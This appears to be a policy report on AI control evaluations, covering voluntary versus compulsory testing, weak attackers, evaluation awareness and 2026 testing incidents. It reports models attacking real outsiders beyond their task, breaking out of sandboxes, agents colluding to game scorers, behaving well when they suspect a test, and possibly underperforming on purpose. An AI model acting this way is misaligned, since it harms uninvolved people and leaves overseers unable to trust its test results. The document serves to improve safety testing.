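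### Outside testers' access to AI developers

If an AI developer refuses to take part in a test, testers cannot buy a copy of its model and test it anyway. With the developer's consent, they can use its internal data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, which examined how quickly the company's models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

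Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since competitors would value details of how a company speeds up its research. But readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to, and they have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

In a separate review, also published in November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an evaluator that depends on consent can still publish unwelcome findings. Neither document was a control evaluation, but anyone testing Anthropic's safeguards would need similar access and could face similar redactions.

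METR's case also shows how voluntary access can penalise openness. Anthropic received public criticism because it let an evaluator look closely enough to find something to criticise. A developer that refused access would have avoided this criticism. If the public treats the absence of criticism as a good sign, other developers will have a reason to refuse, just as vendors have a reason to skip a test they might do badly in.

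Governments can put more pressure on developers than an evaluator can. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

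A developer that has seen the government block a competitor's models may not feel free to decline a request for access, which could bring more developers into the framework than goodwill alone. But an unofficial requirement lacks some advantages of a legal one, such as published criteria, equal treatment and a right of appeal. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were withholding details, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests are or whether every developer faces the same ones.

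The timing of access is also wrong for AI control. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A test in the last 30 days before release would come after much of the risk from internal agents had arisen.

### Whether AI control tests should be compulsory

Voluntary tests have advantages. Developers know where their safeguards are likely to be weak, and a law can more easily force them to hand over records than to share that knowledge. They may also be more willing to try difficult tests if there is no penalty for failing. Programmes can attract volunteers by offering something useful in return. For example, ANSI (2026), the US standards body, told developers in its notice about NIST's AI testing programme that they could compare their models with others without organising their own evaluation.

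These advantages matter most for learning how to build better safeguards. Incomplete participation is a much more serious problem when the aim is to protect the public, because people cannot avoid an untested developer's agents the way a buyer can avoid an untested product.

Suppose the agents at each of five developers make one serious attempt to cause harm a year. Three developers volunteer for testing, and their safeguards miss 1% of attempts. The other two refuse, and their safeguards miss 20%. The expected number of successful attempts is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.20, or 0.43 a year. A report on the three volunteers would be accurate and reassuring, but it would leave out the two developers that account for 93% of that total.

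Control evaluations should therefore be compulsory for any developer whose internal agents could cause severe harm. The duty should start when the developer begins to use such an agent, not when it releases the model. A regulator should choose the tester and pay it from a fund to which all these developers contribute, so that no developer can punish a tester for a harsh result by taking its fee elsewhere. Developers would still help set up the tests and could challenge errors, but could not withdraw after seeing the results.

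Compulsory testing also has drawbacks. Companies may do only what the law requires, and they may lobby for an easier test instead of withdrawing from a hard one. The regulator would also need staff who understand the safeguards well enough to notice when a developer is being unhelpful. Private, voluntary exercises should continue alongside the compulsory test, because they let developers try out new safeguards and discuss failures frankly. Developers should not be able to advertise those results or substitute them for the official ones.

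Until such a law exists, testers can make voluntary evaluations more informative. They should ask developers to commit to several years of tests before the developers know which attacks to expect. They should also publish a list of every developer they invited, with whether each accepted, refused or withdrew, and the stated reasons. When a developer redacts a finding, the tester should say how much its conclusion depends on the missing evidence and whether it agrees that the redaction was necessary.

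## Tests in which the attacker is an AI model, 2025 to 2026

When no attack succeeds in a control evaluation, the attacker may have been weak or unwilling, and the safeguards may not be good. Security testers have had little need to solve this problem because paid red teams have every reason to try hard.

### Failed attacks and weak attackers

Three quantities determine how often a test ends in harm:

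**Harm rate = *a* × *s* × *m***

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model makes a serious attempt, *s* is the share of those attempts that would succeed without safeguards, and *m* is the share of those capable attacks that the safeguards miss. Suppose the model makes a serious attempt in 40 of 100 runs, and 20 of those attempts would succeed without safeguards. If the safeguards miss four of these 20 attacks, the developer can truthfully report that 96% of runs ended without harm, although the safeguards missed a fifth of the attacks that could have caused harm.

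A weak attacker also increases the number of runs a test needs. If only one run in five contains a capable attack, it takes about 295 runs to get the 59 capable attacks needed to show a miss rate below 5%.

Testers can correct for this by running the same scenarios with the safeguards off. In the example, the model would succeed in 20 of 100 runs. Dividing the harm rate with safeguards (4%) by the rate without them (20%) gives the miss rate of 20%. This calculation assumes that the model tries equally hard in both conditions. If the model succeeds in only two of 100 runs without safeguards, a perfect result with them on should not count, because there was almost nothing to stop.

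Running without safeguards does not show whether a weak attacker lacks skill or effort. Testers can check this by giving the model a harmless version of each task, such as copying a public file past the same obstacles that protect a secret one. If it completes 90% of the harmless tasks but only 30% of the harmful ones, it is probably refusing or holding back. If it fails at both, it probably lacks skill, though a model that deliberately did badly on both would produce the same results.

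Tests should count refusals separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. Some models often refused the tasks. Refusing a task is not sabotage, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do in a task it accepted.

A larger experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a model's reasons for stopping also matter. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they might attack an outsider to complete a hacking exercise. When a model did not go through with the attack,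 the researchers read its written reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
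| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were easier to overcome or if it were more skilled. The stated reasons are not conclusive, since models often gave several and their written reasoning may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

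Nobody had told these models to attack outsiders, so the percentages measure what the models tend to do rather than how well any safeguards work. In a control evaluation, the red team would instruct or train the model to attack. The red team should still sort the failed attacks by cause, because only the attacks that the safeguards stopped are evidence that the safeguards work.

### A network with no planted route

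A hacking test that AISI published in December 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's ability. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company, while the new one, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no planted route for the attacker to find. The models had to gain administrator control of an invented company's research systems, with no guidance beyond that goal.

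OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen no successful attacks on the network. The red team in a control evaluation therefore needs an attacker at least as capable as the agent the safeguards are for, and a good result goes out of date when the developer deploys a stronger agent.

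Time limits can also make an attacker look weaker than it is. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester who stopped every run after 40 hours would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. A real agent may have weeks, so testers should state the time limit and check whether the success rate was still rising at that point.

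It is becoming harder for developers to show that an agent lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

Zero Energy also shows what a tester gains and loses by giving up a script. In a scripted attack such as MITRE's, the tester knows every step and can compare how different products handle it. If a simulated network has a planted route, the tester knows that a solution exists and can measure how far each model gets. Without a planted route, a success reveals a weakness the designers had not intended, but a failure could mean either that the network is secure or that the attacker was not good enough.

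An unplanned route may also result from the tester's own mistake. A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real networks contain such errors too, so the models' success is still some evidence of their ability, but they might have taken longer or failed if AISI had set up the network correctly.

AISI lists other limits: the models' own safeguards were off, the network lacked recent software updates, and one Windows protection did not work in the simulation. Automated endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. The result therefore shows that the models could find a way through, but not whether a security team would have stopped them first.

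### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness could undermine tests even when the attacker is skilled. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The figure does not measure how often the model was confident of being in a test or how often it changed its behaviour. It also needs to be compared with how often the model raises the same suspicion in real tasks. If that rate is 95%, the model can hardly tell tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If the rate is only 5%, the model could be behaving well in tests because it suspects it is being tested.

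Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Investigators examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether treating the situation as a test influenced a substantive choice. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 showed awareness by this measure in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% partly because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. The two organisations also used different scenarios.

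Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to measure its awareness of being tested. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When AISI asked afterwards what the test was for, the model's answers named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question may have prompted those answers, so the true rate of awareness during the task is probably between the two figures.

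Awareness of being tested also seems to be highest where testers most need reliable results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

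Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely, to see whether its models would reach outside it. Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

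If Mythos 5.2 never reached outside the sandbox when it suspected a test, the 3.1% came entirely from the other scenarios. Its rate in those would be 6.2% if it was suspicious in half of all scenarios, and 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5, if it was suspicious in 90%. The improvement could therefore be almost entirely real or mostly an effect of suspicion. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing separate rates for scenarios with and without signs that the model suspected a test.

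cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measured awareness in Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had tried an experiment of this kind by suppressing the internal signals of awareness, and the model then did somewhat worse on measures of alignment. This is better evidence than a comparison of suspicious and unsuspicious runs, which may differ in other ways. It could still understate the effect if some awareness took a form that the method did not suppress.

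AISI's researchers also read individual runs of Opus 5.5 and found that the model generally did not attack when it suspected an alignment test. They could not say how much of the improvement in newer Claude models came from better training and how much from greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, but both explanations could be true.

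A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated, but doesn't suspect a test of its alignment, may instead become more likely to attack because it concludes that nobody will be hurt. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would attack in a real setting. In a control evaluation, this suspicion could again favour the safeguards, because an attacker that thinks nothing is real may be careless and easier to catch.

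Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is more realistic. In 2025, AISI built a detailed imitation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri, a standard tool. AISI also ran the imitation on tasks based on its own everyday use of a coding agent. If a model takes even those for a test, the cause is probably the simulated surroundings rather than the task.

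A model's awareness that it is being tested is a smaller problem for a control evaluation than for an alignment test. An alignment test has to find out what the model does of its own accord, so its results can be misleading if the model suspects a test. In a control evaluation, the red team can tell the model about the test and ask it to attack as well as it can. This works if the model cooperates, but a model that wants the company to trust the safeguards could hold back to make them look strong. Testers can guard against this by also using human attackers and models from other developers, which are less likely to hold back in the same way.

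### What the 2026 testing incidents show about test design

In several tests during 2026, models reached real systems outside the test, which the testers had not planned for. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

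Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had access. Anthropic came across these while collecting material for METR, and only then found the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A tester who automatically records which connections each run could make, and tries to reach the outside world before starting, would not have to work out afterwards which runs had access.

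Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time, so the incident did not involve a false assumption of isolation. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had wanted to give the model the tools a real attacker would have, but this realism exposed people who had never agreed to take part.

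AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor runs live and reassessed its test designs. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards fail, so it needs a second, independent barrier to protect the public if they do.

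A different problem arose in the July incident at OpenAI, where the agents worked on the scoring instead of the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

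In a control evaluation, an agent that can influence the scoring could make a failed attack look successful, or a successful one look like a failure. The tester should keep the scoring system out of the agent's reach and have people confirm a sample of the scores by checking whether the simulated harm occurred.

The messages also undermine the statistics. Testers normally treat runs as independent trials, but agents that exchange ideas will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two results were only 0.1, the correction for clustered data that applies to MITRE's sub-steps would reduce 1,200 runs to the equivalent of about ten independent ones. Before counting runs as independent, a tester has to verify that they did not influence each other.

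After its own incident, AISI used replays to investigate what had influenced Mythos 5. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work so it can continue. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before the attack, added facts to it and let the model carry on with simulated tools. Some of the added facts made clear that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

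After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Testers therefore cannot replace an attack test with an interview, because a model's judgement when asked may differ from its behaviour during a task.

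AISI added randomly chosen facts in growing numbers, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. Changing one fact at a time would show how much each one mattered. A control evaluation could use the same method to replay an attack from the moment a safeguard stopped it, with only that safeguard removed. If the model then completes the attack, the safeguard prevented real harm in the test, but if the model still fails, the safeguard made little difference.

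A weakness of replays is that the model may suspect the situation is simulated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because the model suspected this too often. Testers should decide before the test how much suspicion makes a result unusable, or they may be tempted to discard only the results they dislike.

### Where scenarios can come from

Without MITRE's stock of public reports, a control evaluation has three possible sources of scenarios, each of which misses something.

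**Incident records** show what models have done without any instruction to cause harm. AISI based a simulated test on incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. It ran the test before GPT-6 Astra's release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the results by late September. Testers can also compare a simulated attack with the original incident to see whether the simulation is realistic.

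But the models in these incidents were doing hacking exercises with their usual safeguards off, so the records are a poor guide to how an agent might falsify research or mislead the staff who supervise it. The records also contain only what somebody noticed, and clumsy attacks are easier to notice than careful ones. Basing every scenario on these records would repeat the bias in MITRE's choice of well-studied groups.

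In **an analysis of access**, testers first list the systems the agent can read, change or send messages through. They then choose a serious harm and work backwards to the actions needed to cause it. For example, an agent that can edit payment software but not release it could cause a loss only if a person approved the change or the release process had a flaw. The tester would write one scenario for each of these possibilities. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives the general reason for starting with access, which is that greater access and higher stakes increase the potential harm.

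An analysis of an agent's permissions covers harms that have never happened, but it depends on an accurate list of those permissions. Anthropic's four incidents involved access that the testers did not know about. An agent with 30 permissions also has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so testers have to guess which combinations are dangerous. The analysis shows only what an agent could do, not how likely it is to try.

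**Open-ended search by a red team** can find combinations that nobody guessed, as the models did on Zero Energy. A run costs a median of $168, so repeating the search is cheap compared with building the environment. But the search is limited by the attacker's ability, and the attacker may keep returning to its easiest route. As with any unscripted test, the results are also hard to compare between developers.

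The access analysis should come first, because it is the only one of the three that starts from the harms the public cares about. Incident records can then make the scenarios more realistic, and the red team can search for missed routes to the same harms. Any new route it finds can become a fixed scenario for later tests.

Testers can also estimate how many weaknesses a search has missed by using two red teams that do not communicate. The method comes from counting wild animals. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain. If only three appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 100, of which the teams have found 32. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Two teams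 using the same AI model would probably find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones, making the estimate too low.
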